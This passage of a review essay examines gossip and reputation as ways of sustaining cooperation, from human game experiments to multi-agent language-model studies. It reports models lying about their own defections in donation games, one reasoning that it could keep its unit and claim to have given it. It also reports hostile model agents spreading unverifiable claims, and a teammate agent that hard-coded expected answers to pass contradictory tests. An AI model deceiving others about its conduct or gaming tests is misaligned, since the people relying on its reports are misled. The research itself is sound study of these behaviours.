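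The collapse in the top row follows from the size of the updates. At the default settings, a receiver raises its opinion of a cooperative partner by 0.5, but two negative messages lower its opinions of other agents by a total of 1, so its average opinion falls even if every agent it meets cooperates. True gossip avoids this and helps agents direct their cooperation toward partners that also cooperate. In the first 500 rounds, about half of cooperative acts went to partners that defected. That share fell as information spread, although the amount of cooperation hardly changed.

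Cooperation rises to 100% because agents reward one another for gossiping, rather than because sanctions improve, so the rise is a weaker argument for rewarding honest senders than it seems. Even agents that have just broken the norm can earn this reward. A defector loses 0.5 in reputation with its partner, but it can regain that by gossiping honestly to the same partner. The 35% result has a similar cause, since receivers mistake slanderers for honest senders and the resulting goodwill offsets some of the damage from the slander.

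Suspicion also harms the sender. Under a single reputation, an honest agent loses its listeners' cooperation if they usually think it malicious, even when no target has retaliated and every report was true. The data buyer would face this risk whenever it warned a competitor. A double reputation removes the risk because a listener that doubts the warning only gives it less weight. Repage similarly separates sellers' reputations from informants', but it rates informants by comparing their reports with experience, which is sounder than guessing at their motives.

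When all gossip is negative and receivers recognise it as malicious, they ignore it and rely on their own experience alone, so cooperation survives but gains nothing from the gossip. The simulations test true and negative gossip separately, so they do not cover the harder task of telling honest senders from malicious ones in the same group.

*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* recommends combining the two systems. Receivers should cooperate more with senders whose motives seem good. If the motives seem selfish, they should discount the message but keep cooperating with the sender. This conflicts with the earlier argument for penalising false reports, but it makes sense where receivers often misread motives, because it spares honest senders from punishment. However, agents in the model never change their motives, so a penalty could not persuade a slanderer to stop. A marketplace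 has more reason to penalise slanderers if its members can learn that slander goes unpunished.

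## Studies of people: gossip compared with direct punishment

Most of the measured evidence on retaliation comes from experiments and surveys with people. In the simulations, no target retaliated against the sender of a report. Designers of artificial agents also borrow from research on people. In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, for example, Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) gave simulated agents motives that psychologists had found in human gossipers, such as protecting the group or venting emotion.

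### Notes and fines in the same game

In the simulated public goods game described earlier, gossip and fines together worked best in large groups. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, tested whether people would also cooperate most when they could use both. They recruited 265 Americans online to play in groups of four. In each of four rounds, players received 10 points and put as many as they liked into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. Players then saw what the others had given and moved to a new group, never meeting the same person twice.

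Some players could write notes about members of their group for free, and those members' next partners read the notes before playing. One note read, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk". Other players could fine members of their group, paying 1 point for every 3 points they took away. A third set of players could do both, and a control group could do neither.

Players who could gossip contributed 7.4 points per round on average, compared with 6.4 for those who could not. Average contributions were 7.2 points with the option to punish and 6.6 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for gossip came very close (p = 0.051). Punishment seemed to work only in the last two rounds, so it might have had a larger effect in a longer game. Wu and colleagues found no sign that gossip and punishment reinforced each other.

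The differences in earnings were clearer. The table shows average earnings over the four rounds, calculated from the means and differences the researchers report. Players would have earned 40 points each if their group had contributed nothing and 80 if it had contributed everything.

| What players could do | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Neither gossip nor punish | 63.3 |
| Punish | 48.5 |
| Gossip | 66.7 |
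| Both | 61.8 |

Punishment alone reduced the average player's earnings by nearly 15 points. Gossip alone raised them by only 3.4 points, about the standard error for comparisons like this one. Gossip had a large benefit when players could also punish, and Wu and colleagues note that players with both options punished less. Most of the gain from gossip in this experiment therefore came from players spending less on fining others and losing less to fines.

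Gossip also had a short-lived after-effect. The same people then played two rounds of a trust game without gossip or punishment. In this game, an investor sends some of 10 points to a responder, the experimenters triple it, and the responder decides how much to return. Those who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32% among those who had not. Earlier punishment made no difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that simply being able to communicate may explain part of these effects.

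The design favored gossip in that notes were free to send and the target of a note never met its author again. But it also limited gossip's effect, because receivers could respond to a bad note only by contributing less, which also hurt the innocent members of their new group. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which gossip increased cooperation more when people could exclude free-riders.

Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski found that people want punishment to be available even when they rarely use it. In their experiment, described in the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006), students played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round they chose between a group where they could only build a reputation and one where they could also pay to punish. Players could refuse to help those with a bad reputation. At first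 70% avoided the group with punishment, but more and more of them moved there as the game went on.

In that group, players used costly punishment two thirds less than in a version without reputations, and they contributed more than in any other version of the game. When they did punish free-riders, they punished them more harshly. Reputations came from conduct that others could observe, so nobody had to report anything. A visible record can evidently replace much of the punishment people would otherwise pay for. The result doesn't show whether a record could replace all of that punishment, because players still faced the threat of a heavy fine.

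### When punished players hit back

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gave punished players a chance to take revenge. Students in groups of four played ten periods and started each one with 20 units of money. Every unit a player contributed returned 0.4 units to each member of the group. Players then saw one another's contributions and could buy punishment points, each of which cut the target's income for that period by 10%. One point cost 1 unit and ten points cost 30. Finally, players learned who had punished them and could buy points against those members only.

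Players retaliated against 25% of 136 punishments when groups changed every period, and against 30% of 91 when groups stayed together. A purely self-interested player would never retaliate, because revenge costs money and earns nothing. In the stable groups, about 44% of the retaliations matched the original punishment and another 41% exceeded it.

In the earlier formula for the sender's cost, pᵢ was therefore 1 in this experiment and pᵣ was between 0.25 and 0.3, close to the 0.3 invented for the worked examples. The true risk of revenge was probably higher, because players who expected it had good reason not to punish, and their cases are missing from the count. The figures also concern fines, and people may respond differently to a warning that loses them future partners.

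Nikiforakis ran a small control session in which nobody could retaliate. The table compares it with the main experiment for groups that stayed together. Contributions are out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment | Last period with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation impossible (3 groups) | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Retaliation possible (6 groups) | 3.5 | 8.4 | about 3 |

Punishment more than doubled contributions in both cases, but the improvement did not last when players could retaliate. These players punished less often than those in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter that ruled out revenge, despite seeing more free-riding. Only 30% of punished players then contributed more, compared with 89% in stable groups in the earlier experiment. One player bought 77 punishment points during the game without getting the group to cooperate.

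In most periods, players earned less than they would have without punishment. The published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reaches the same conclusion and also finds that cooperators become less willing to punish.

The threat of revenge also deters bystanders from punishing. In a three-person game in *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014), many people retaliated against third parties who had punished them, even though they played only once. This threat made third parties much less willing to punish selfish behaviour. Yet people behaved no more selfishly than when retaliation was impossible, which the researchers call puzzling. Perhaps those tempted to be selfish did not foresee that third parties would punish less. With repeated play they could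 have found out, as Nikiforakis's free-riders apparently did.

Anonymity may have made revenge more damaging in Nikiforakis's experiment. He gave players new numbers every period, so nobody could recognise a free-rider or an avenger from earlier periods. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players kept the same numbers throughout. The possibility of retaliation did not lower cooperation compared with earlier results, and cooperation depended mainly on whether players could communicate. A lasting identity exposes a sender to revenge, but it also lets others see who takes revenge and hold it against them.

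### Confrontation and gossip in daily life

Players in laboratory experiments can use only the sanctions the experimenter provides. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked people what they did outside the laboratory. Each evening for two weeks, 257 Dutch adults received a survey on their phones asking whether they had experienced or learned of behaviour they thought wrong. They reported about 1,500 cases.

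Participants told someone else about the behaviour in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided the offender in 35%. When they were present and could have confronted the offender, gossip and confrontation were about equally common. Gossip was therefore more common overall partly because people can gossip about an offender who has already left.

The choice also depended on power. The table converts the study's regression coefficients into approximate chances, starting from the average rates. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how morally wrong the behaviour was.

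| Situation | Confront | Gossip | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 35% | 44% | 35% |
| Participant one point more powerful relative to the offender | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Behaviour one point more wrong | 32% | 50% | 41% |

The cheated data buyer that depends on the seller's live feed is like a participant with little power, while a customer too large to lose is like a powerful one. According to Molho and colleagues, powerful people can confront offenders because they have less to fear from retaliation. The researchers explain the effect of severity similarly, suggesting that someone who commits a serious offence may also be more willing and able to retaliate. This would make direct punishment less effective, because people would confront offenders least over the worst offences.

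The study did not measure retaliation, however, and powerless people may instead avoid confrontation because the offender would ignore it. Participants were also more likely to confront offenders they valued more, and the odds of confrontation were nearly three times as high when the participants were the victims. Both findings suggest that people confront offenders when they could gain from changing the offender's behaviour, as well as when it is safe.

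Some of this gossip may not have been a sanction. Molho and colleagues counted any occasion when a participant told someone about the behaviour in the offender's absence. This includes complaining to a spouse about a rude stranger, which is unlikely to stop other people from dealing with the stranger.

### What people approve of in 57 societies

A sender may also lose standing with listeners who disapprove of gossip. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people in 57 countries how appropriate various responses were to violations such as taking too much of a shared resource or wearing headphones at a funeral. On a scale from 0 to 5, doing nothing averaged 2.67, an angry remark 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoiding the person 2.02.

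People rated an angry remark as the most appropriate response in 26 countries and doing nothing as the most appropriate in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the highest-rated response after doing nothing. These ratings mostly concern minor offences, but people in nearly every country found gossip more appropriate when the behaviour was worse.

Approval of gossip was higher in richer countries (a correlation of 0.58 with median income) and lower in countries where people accept large differences in power (−0.43). The Dutch result that less powerful people gossip more is compatible with this, because it compares individuals within one country rather than approval across countries. People may well use a sanction that those around them consider improper.

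Smith School of Business' *Why Gossip is a Superpower of Norm Enforcement* reports a possible reason for the effect of income. In richer countries, people's social circles overlap less, so a gossiper has less reason to worry that the listener is close to the offender. In the cost formula, this means the target is less likely to identify the sender. The survey did not test this explanation, and richer and poorer countries also differ in many other ways.

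Eriksson and colleagues also found that countries which rated gossip as more appropriate tended to rate ostracism as less appropriate (a correlation of −0.57). This fits poorly with the theory of reputational sanctions, in which gossip works because listeners then avoid the offender. If people readily pass on a story but think it wrong to shun anyone over it, few will act on it, however widely it spreads. The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers adjusted each person's ratings to a common average, so a high rating for one response tends to lower the others.

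### How often people lie

In one experiment that Testori and colleagues review, 75% of gossip messages were true, 7% were untrue, and the rest were unclear. But the senders had no reason to lie, so the result shows little about how truthful rivals in a market would be.

*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an experiment with 160 students in Valencia, divided into groups of 16. The students took the names of moons and played public goods games in fours. Between games, they had five minutes to send messages saying that another player did or did not cooperate. Each message began with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that". At the end, two randomly chosen leaders picked teams for a more valuable game. In the competitive version, only the team that contributed more was paid, so players had reason to make themselves look better than others.

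About 62% of the "I know" messages were true and 22% were false. In the other 16%, senders claimed to know about players they had never played with. Of the "Someone told me" messages, 39% reversed what the sender had last heard about the target. In the earlier survey of imagined situations, people who chose to lie tended to present the lie as hearsay. These students did much the same with real money at stake, even though nobody could fine them for lying.

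Across both versions, players who contributed 10 points more on average (out of 50) also had a share of true messages about four percentage points higher. The link was clear only in the competitive version, where cooperators had the most to gain if leaders could tell them apart from free-riders. A sender's own record of cooperation therefore gives a receiver only weak evidence of the sender's honesty.

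Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, studied 320 people who played trust games and gossiped about their partners. A sizeable minority of messages were lies, and lies were twice as common when gossipers competed with one another. Trust did not measurably fall. The paper gives two reasons: the people being gossiped about did not adjust to the lies, and some lies did good. Many of them exaggerated real conduct, making a selfish player sound worse or a fair one better.

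Investors who acted on exaggerated messages about trustworthy partners earned as much as those who acted on the truth when there was no competition, but less when there was. Exaggeration is therefore harmless only while the sender has no interest in the receiver's failure. A data buyer whose competitors read its warnings stands to gain if they fail.

Receivers offer some protection against lies, but they punish liars unreliably. In the experiments reported in *Is it costly to deceive?*, people were more inclined to believe honest gossip than dishonest gossip. They also treated gossipers better when they thought them honest, but they sometimes guessed wrong, so honest gossipers did not always get better treatment. This informal penalty for a false report is therefore weaker than what a marketplace with access to delivery records could impose.

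### Is gossip a cheap way to enforce norms?

Feinberg and colleagues argue that gossip is a low-cost form of punishment, and part of their evidence concerns why people gossip. In experiments they review, people who watched someone act selfishly became frustrated and physically agitated, and both reactions eased once they had warned the person's next partner. People sent these warnings even when they had to pay for them out of their own earnings. The same kind of anger leads people to pay for direct punishment, so gossip lets them act on that anger for less.

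They add that gossip should be most effective in small societies, where each listener makes up a larger share of a violator's possible partners. They concede that gossipers risk retaliation and damage to their own reputations, and that nobody had measured the costs and benefits of gossip well. A gossiper may even benefit overall, by appearing well connected or trustworthy, or because others behave better towards someone known to gossip.

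In *A Goal Framing Theory of Gossip*, Wittek and Giardini (2023) find the "virtually costless" account incomplete. In their theory, three kinds of goals compete for a person's attention: feeling good now (hedonic), improving one's resources (gain) and doing what is proper (normative). Gossip affects reputations only when the normative goal is prominent. Because the hedonic goal usually wins, most gossip is entertainment or relief and has no strong effect on reputations.

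The two views partly agree. Feinberg and colleagues stress how common gossip is, but if Wittek and Giardini are right, most of it doesn't enforce norms. Laboratory experiments can't settle how much of it does, because they bring norms to mind by placing people in a game about fairness, showing them who cheated and asking them for a message to the cheat's next partner. Such experiments show what gossip can achieve under favourable conditions.

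Feinberg and colleagues' evidence is harder for goal framing theory to accommodate. People felt better after sending a warning, which looks like a hedonic reward, but the warning also gave the next partner useful information. A report can have an effect even if the gossiper is not thinking about norms. Its effect depends more on whether it is accurate and whether the receiver cares about the offence. Motives can still distort the content. In Testori and colleagues' simulation, agents that gossiped to vent their feelings passed on only bad experiences, and cooperation fell below the level seen without gossip.

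### What may not carry over to artificial agents

People pay to warn strangers partly because doing so relieves their anger. A program designed to maximise its owner's profit gets no such relief, so unless its designer gives it another reason to report, it will leave reporting to others (second-order free-riding), even when a report costs a fraction of a cent.

Programs may retaliate more or less often than people did in experiments. Nikiforakis's players retaliated at a loss, which a profit-maximising program would not do in a single encounter. In a lasting market, the same program might retaliate against every complaint if that discouraged future ones. A designer therefore needs to work out what a target would gain by retaliating, rather than assume that a quarter of targets will do so.

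Shame and concern for one's good name may explain why people in Wu and colleagues' experiment remained more trustworthy after gossip was no longer possible. An agent that cares only about payoffs would stop cooperating as soon as reports could no longer reach its partners. People also find it hard to change identities. Each Valencia student kept a single moon name for the whole session, whereas the owner of a program can run many copies or register a new account after every fraud.

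Lying takes people some effort because they have to invent a story and keep it consistent, and many feel uncomfortable doing so. A program that writes fluent text can easily produce thousands of consistent false complaints. The 22% rate of false first-hand messages in Valencia came from students who each used a single name and chose from preset wordings in two five-minute stages. In a marketplace of programs, one dishonest seller could push the share of false messages far higher.

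## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Most of the simulations described earlier could not test deterrence because their violators never changed their behaviour. Language models and agents that learn from rewards can behave differently when they risk a bad reputation.

### Gossip among self-interested language models

Zhu and colleagues tested their propositions about the donation game with ALIGN, a framework in which copies of a language model post judgements of one another. Nine agents play 36 rounds. A different pair meets in each round, so every pair meets once, and each agent is the donor four times. A gift lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and sets γ, the weight on the next round, at 0.99.

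After each encounter, the recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a message to everybody. Donors see all earlier messages before they decide, and they are told in their prompt that the recipient will post about what they do.

The researchers ran eight models five times each. The table shows the percentage of encounters in which donors gave. Except in the "known last round" column, the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 rounds.

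| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |

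Gossip raised cooperation in every model, from 0–36% to 60–100%. The last two columns are better evidence of deterrence. In those two conditions agents still post messages, but a good reputation is worth little, either because the game has a known end or because future payoffs are heavily discounted. With these payoffs, the theory requires a discount factor γ of at least 0.2 for cooperation. DeepSeek's reasoning mode, Qwen3 and o4-mini almost stopped giving in both conditions, so they had apparently been giving to protect future income.

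GPT-4o Mini kept giving when it had nothing to gain, so its 99% result is weak evidence of deterrence. Something else in the gossip condition must have affected it, perhaps an association between being watched and behaving well, learned from human writing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have absorbed human assumptions about reputation and punishment.

The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard errors above 20 percentage points for Gemini and Qwen3 under gossip. The prompts in the main tests explained how to look for an equilibrium, but removing that explanation only lowered average cooperation across the eight models from 86% to 83%.

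Another test resembles the data market. Six sellers choose between high and low quality, and low quality saves them 1 per sale. Six buyers can order a customised product, order a standard one or refuse to buy. A customised product earns the seller more but is worth buying only if its quality is high. When buyers could post reviews, sellers running DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised their share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and customised orders rose from 8% to 95%.

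Better conduct did not always raise sellers' earnings. With reviews, Kimi K2's sellers also supplied high quality in 99% of cases, up from 26%, but only 38% of orders were customised. These sellers earned 0.76 per round, compared with 1.05 without reviews, while buyers' earnings doubled. GPT-4o Mini's sellers hardly responded to reviews, supplying high quality in 13% of cases.

Sending messages was free in all of these games. Each message carried the sender's name, but the target never met that sender again and so could not retaliate directly. Recipients also had to post something. The experiments therefore show what happens once reports exist, but not whether a self-interested model would pay or take a risk to send one.

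### Defectors, liars and bare signals

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never posted. The others gave to it less often as its record grew, and most of their messages about it were negative. This protected the other agents but could not deter the defector, because its behaviour was fixed.

In a harder test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most of the models, honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The honest agents compared the accusations with their own experience and with other witnesses' posts. With only two liars, there were plenty of honest witnesses to compare, but there may not be when one party controls many Sybil identities.

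Some models posted falsehoods without being told to lie. Gemini congratulated a defector on cooperating, and Qwen3 condemned a donor that had just given and advised others to refuse it. The models also often withheld criticism. In a second game, where both partners choose at the same time, only about 43% of reasoning models' messages about defections and 38% of chat models' had a negative tone. Mutual defection may partly explain this.

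Two further changes reduced cooperation more than the colluders did. One let donors post their own account of what they had done, and the other limited recipients to sending a 1 or a 0 instead of a message. In half of the binary tests, all agents were told that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. In the rest, the signals had no agreed meaning. The table shows cooperation in each case and how often donors' own accounts were true.

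| Model | Full messages | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | Messages and self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
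| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 | 97 |
| Average | 86 | 77 | 43 | 58 | 71 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation when donors can lie about themselves, but this holds for five of the eight models. In the other three, cooperation fell to 22% or less, and Llama lied about nearly every defection. In one run, Qwen3 reasoned that it could keep its unit and claim to have given it, because later agents wouldn't know which of two conflicting messages to believe. The data seller could do the same by answering the buyer's complaint with "we delivered everything". These models ended up poorer as a result, but the threat of being reported doesn't benefit a group if its members don't take it seriously.

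The binary tests separate the effect of having information from the effect of agreeing on how to interpret it. When o4-mini agents agreed on what the signals meant, cooperation rose from 20% to 99%. One o4-mini donor defected because it saw no reason why anybody would reward a 1. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that cooperation collapses when agents choose their own rules for judging others. Models that use ordinary language can avoid this problem because "Max exploited me" already implies a judgement. Programs that exchange only scores need somebody to define what the scores mean.

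### When models prefer to share good news

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a system called RepuNet, in which agents can choose whether to gossip. Each agent keeps a written opinion, with a score from −1 to 1, of itself and of every agent it has met or heard about. After an encounter, an agent updates its opinion and decides whether to tell another agent and whether to keep the one it met as a possible partner. An agent that hears the gossip updates its own opinion and may cut its tie with the agent the gossip is about.

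Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini went through three scenarios, five times each. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee. The money doubled, and the trustee either shared it as promised or kept more. The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

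| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip caused a drop of only two to four percentage points, roughly the variation between runs. Most of the benefit came from agents remembering their own partners and cutting ties with the bad ones. The design limits what gossip can add, because a listener can cut an existing tie but can't form a new one with an agent it has never met. In a group of 20 that interacts repeatedly, agents also soon learn from experience most of what they could learn from gossip. A report matters more to the data buyer's competitors, who might otherwise place their first order with a cheat.

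Gossip had no stated cost. A target could have retaliated by cutting its tie with the gossiper or gossiping back, but the experiment did not measure whether any did.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, according to an automated classifier. Ren and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, prefer to share good news. The figure is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end. If agents had talked about everybody equally often and praised only participants, 85% of the gossip would have been positive anyway.

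If agents really do prefer to share good news, reputation would be a weaker sanction, because it depends on reports of misconduct. Suppose a warning would turn away 40% of the data seller's future buyers, more than the 28% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. If only half of cheated buyers send a warning, a single offence would turn away 20% on average, and cheating would be profitable again. A seller that cheats often would still attract a warning sooner or later, so buyers' reluctance to send warnings would most benefit sellers that cheat occasionally.

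Praise can partly replace reports of misconduct if buyers treat its absence as a warning. Suppose 80% of satisfied customers post praise and cheated customers post nothing. If buyers can see that a seller has filled 50 orders without receiving any praise, they can be almost certain that it is a cheat. But a seller that cheats one customer in five still gets praise from 64% of its customers, which looks much like the 80% an honest seller gets.

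When a record contains only praise, the agents praised have no reason to retaliate, so the sender's only burden is the effort of writing it. A cheat also gains nothing by taking a new name, because the new name comes without praise. But honest newcomers also start without praise, so they face the same "dues" that Friedman and Resnick describe.

### Learners that average one another's opinions

Reinforcement learners start with no knowledge of reputation and adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) varied how far opinions travel among such learners. An agent that sees another behave well or badly records a score of +1 or −1 and blends it with its previous opinion of that agent. It then replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a chosen radius, including itself.

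Suppose one agent has seen a neighbour cheat and holds an opinion of −1, while four agents within its radius have no opinion (0). After averaging, all five hold −0.2. Four more agents now have a negative opinion of the cheat, but all five opinions are much weaker than the witness's original one. Opinions stay private if the radius is zero, and everybody has the same opinion if it is unlimited.

In one experiment, 15 learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five. They ended up always defecting without reputation, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds when reputation was broadcast, whether within either of two limited radii or to everyone. Wu suggests that the radius made little difference because the groups changed every round, so agents soon observed most of the population for themselves.

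In the second game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which stop growing back in areas picked bare. Agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. They rate an agent badly if it takes one of the last apples in view or fires at an agent in good standing.

| | No reputation | Private opinions | Local broadcast | Global broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | about 50 | over 110 | over 110 | over 110, the highest |
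| Sustainability of harvest | lowest | better, but varies widely between runs | higher and steadier | highest |
| Equality | similar to private opinions | similar to no reputation | similar to private opinions | lower |
| Share of beams aimed at agents with a bad reputation | lowest | higher | about the same as private | highest |

Global broadcast produced the most apples but the least equality. Wu's explanation is that everyone targets an agent with a bad reputation, so it is removed repeatedly and has little chance to recover. Local broadcast kept most of the gains without this effect, so wider broadcasting is not always better for the group, even when it strengthens the sanction.

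The experiment is weaker evidence for reputational sanctions than these results suggest, because Wu adds reputation directly to the reward. At every step, an agent's reward is its game payoff plus its reputation, a number between −1 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating. But an agent that always exploits cooperators eventually has a reputation near −1, while one that always cooperates has a reputation near +1, a difference of 2 per round. Cooperating would therefore earn more even if nobody treated defectors differently. This design also helps explain why private opinions worked so well in Harvest, since the reward includes the average of everyone's opinions even when agents keep them to themselves.

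Agents in both games share their opinions truthfully and lose no reward by doing so. In Harvest, the target of a bad opinion could fire its beam at any agent, but it cannot tell from an averaged opinion who first thought badly of it.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) avoids the added reward. A single learner plays the donation game against agents with fixed strategies, and has to learn both when to give and what to say about others. It models how each opponent responds to reputations, and uses that model to trace how its own acts and messages will eventually affect its income. In the main test, it reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, while standard learning methods settled on giving almost nothing.

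When each pair met only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of that benchmark, and it began to send the same signal whatever the other agent had done, though it still gave selectively. The uniform signalling matches the indifference of recipients in Zhu and colleagues' theory. Sending a signal took nothing directly from the sender's payoff, but a bad report could still reduce the sender's later income, because one kind of opponent in the main test gave less to everybody when its own reputation fell. The learner therefore did better by keeping that opponent's reputation high. The effect on the learner's income was similar to that of retaliation, although the opponent was not singling out the learner.

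### Reputation, fines and complaints in one marketplace

These experiments compare outcomes with and without reputation, while Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared reputation with other ways of enforcing a bargain. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gain 3 from each unit of the other two goods they consume. They barter with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

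In every condition, agents could talk and post signed warnings that everyone could read. A warning cost nothing to send, but its target could retaliate, for example by refusing to trade with the sender. The other seven conditions each added one mechanism. The researchers added 16 programmed defectors in three waves over 200 rounds. The last column shows the total utility of an average honest agent.

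| Mechanism | How it works | Direct cost to the enforcer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | none | 1556 |
| Rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can cut or request trading links | none | 1352 |
| Governance | An outside regulator warns, fines and suspends repeat offenders | none for agents | 1288 |
| Talk only | Private messages and public warnings | none | 1209 |
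| Contracts | Signed agreements with a penalty of 6 for breach | none | 1130 |
| Reputation | The system publishes a score for every agent | none | 1105 |
| Complaints | An adjudicator fines the offender 5 and pays the victim 3 | 1 to file, plus 2 if false | 852 |
| Anonymous sanctions | An agent pays to reduce another agent's utility | 1 for every 3 of damage | 685 |

Reputation scores alone did slightly worse than talk, but scores combined with the power to cut links did better. RepuNet also worked mainly because agents could drop bad partners. The scoring may have been too lenient. An agent's score starts at 1, and each trade moves it a tenth of the way towards 1 (a success) or 0 (a defection). A new defector would therefore have started with a perfect score and needed seven defections in a row to fall below 0.5. The system calculated the scores, so no agent had to send a report or risk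 retaliation for sending one.

The two mechanisms that charged the enforcer ranked last. Ng and Shen attribute the failure of anonymous sanctions to second-order free-riding, and say that the filing fee and the fine for false complaints similarly discouraged agents from going to the adjudicator. Neither explanation is sufficient, because if nobody had used these mechanisms, honest agents should have earned about as much as with talk alone. They earned 43% less with sanctions and 30% less with complaints, and the gap was already present in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defectors had arrived.

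Honest agents may have lost so much through sanctions because any agent could be sanctioned, not only defectors. For each unit a punisher spent, the target lost three, so four were lost in total. Sanctions were also anonymous, so an agent named in a signed warning could retaliate against the sender at little loss to itself and without being identified. The study does not report who sanctioned whom, so this explanation is only a possibility.

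Filing a complaint cost 1. A successful complaint brought in 3, for a net gain of 2, while an unsuccessful one drew a fine of 2, for a net loss of 3. Filing was therefore profitable on average when the chance of winning was above 60%. The adjudicator had a public record of every trade, so the fine should have deterred few true complaints. Yet Ng and Shen found that agents rarely brought defectors to the adjudicator. Perhaps the models gave too much weight to a fine they were unlikely to pay. A cheated agent could also protect itself without paying a fee by trading with someone else.

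Mediation did best because it made cheating impossible in the trades it handled, which were 58% of the total. It was also the only mechanism the researchers tested against cleverer opponents, replacing the programmed defectors with language models instructed to do harm. They tried six versions of the instructions. General disinformation lowered honest agents' utility by only 4%, because those agents trusted the public record over unsupported claims. The most harmful version lowered it by 13%. In that version, the language models flooded agents with tempting offers and sent them messages about their partners. These messages cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best deals for somebody else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

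Each condition ran only once. The first set of hostile instructions raised honest agents' utility by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trade it brought, but the increase may equally show how much results vary by chance. The small gap between reputation and talk could easily be noise, though the losses under complaints and sanctions are harder to explain that way.

### Do models report other models?

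Recipients in the ALIGN experiments had to post a message, but Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, let the model choose whether to report. They put three agents running the same model in a team and gave each a coding task in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest program could not pass them all. In some teams, a fourth member, controlled by the researchers, posted in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code, adding "Everyone does it with these broken suites." The researchers then checked whether the agents told the user about this confession in their final reports.

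The agents reported the teammate in about 30% of cases. Telling them that a human auditor read the chat made little difference (31% compared with 29%). Rates varied far more between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the teammate in 90% of cases without an auditor and 97% with one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87% of cases either way. The other five models had rates between 0 and 20%. By these figures, the two Claude models wrote about 108 of the 126 reports.

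Some agents did not report the confession because they never saw it. Agents had to open the chat to read it, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, because it submitted its work as soon as its tests passed. Among agents that had read the confession, about 38% reported it.

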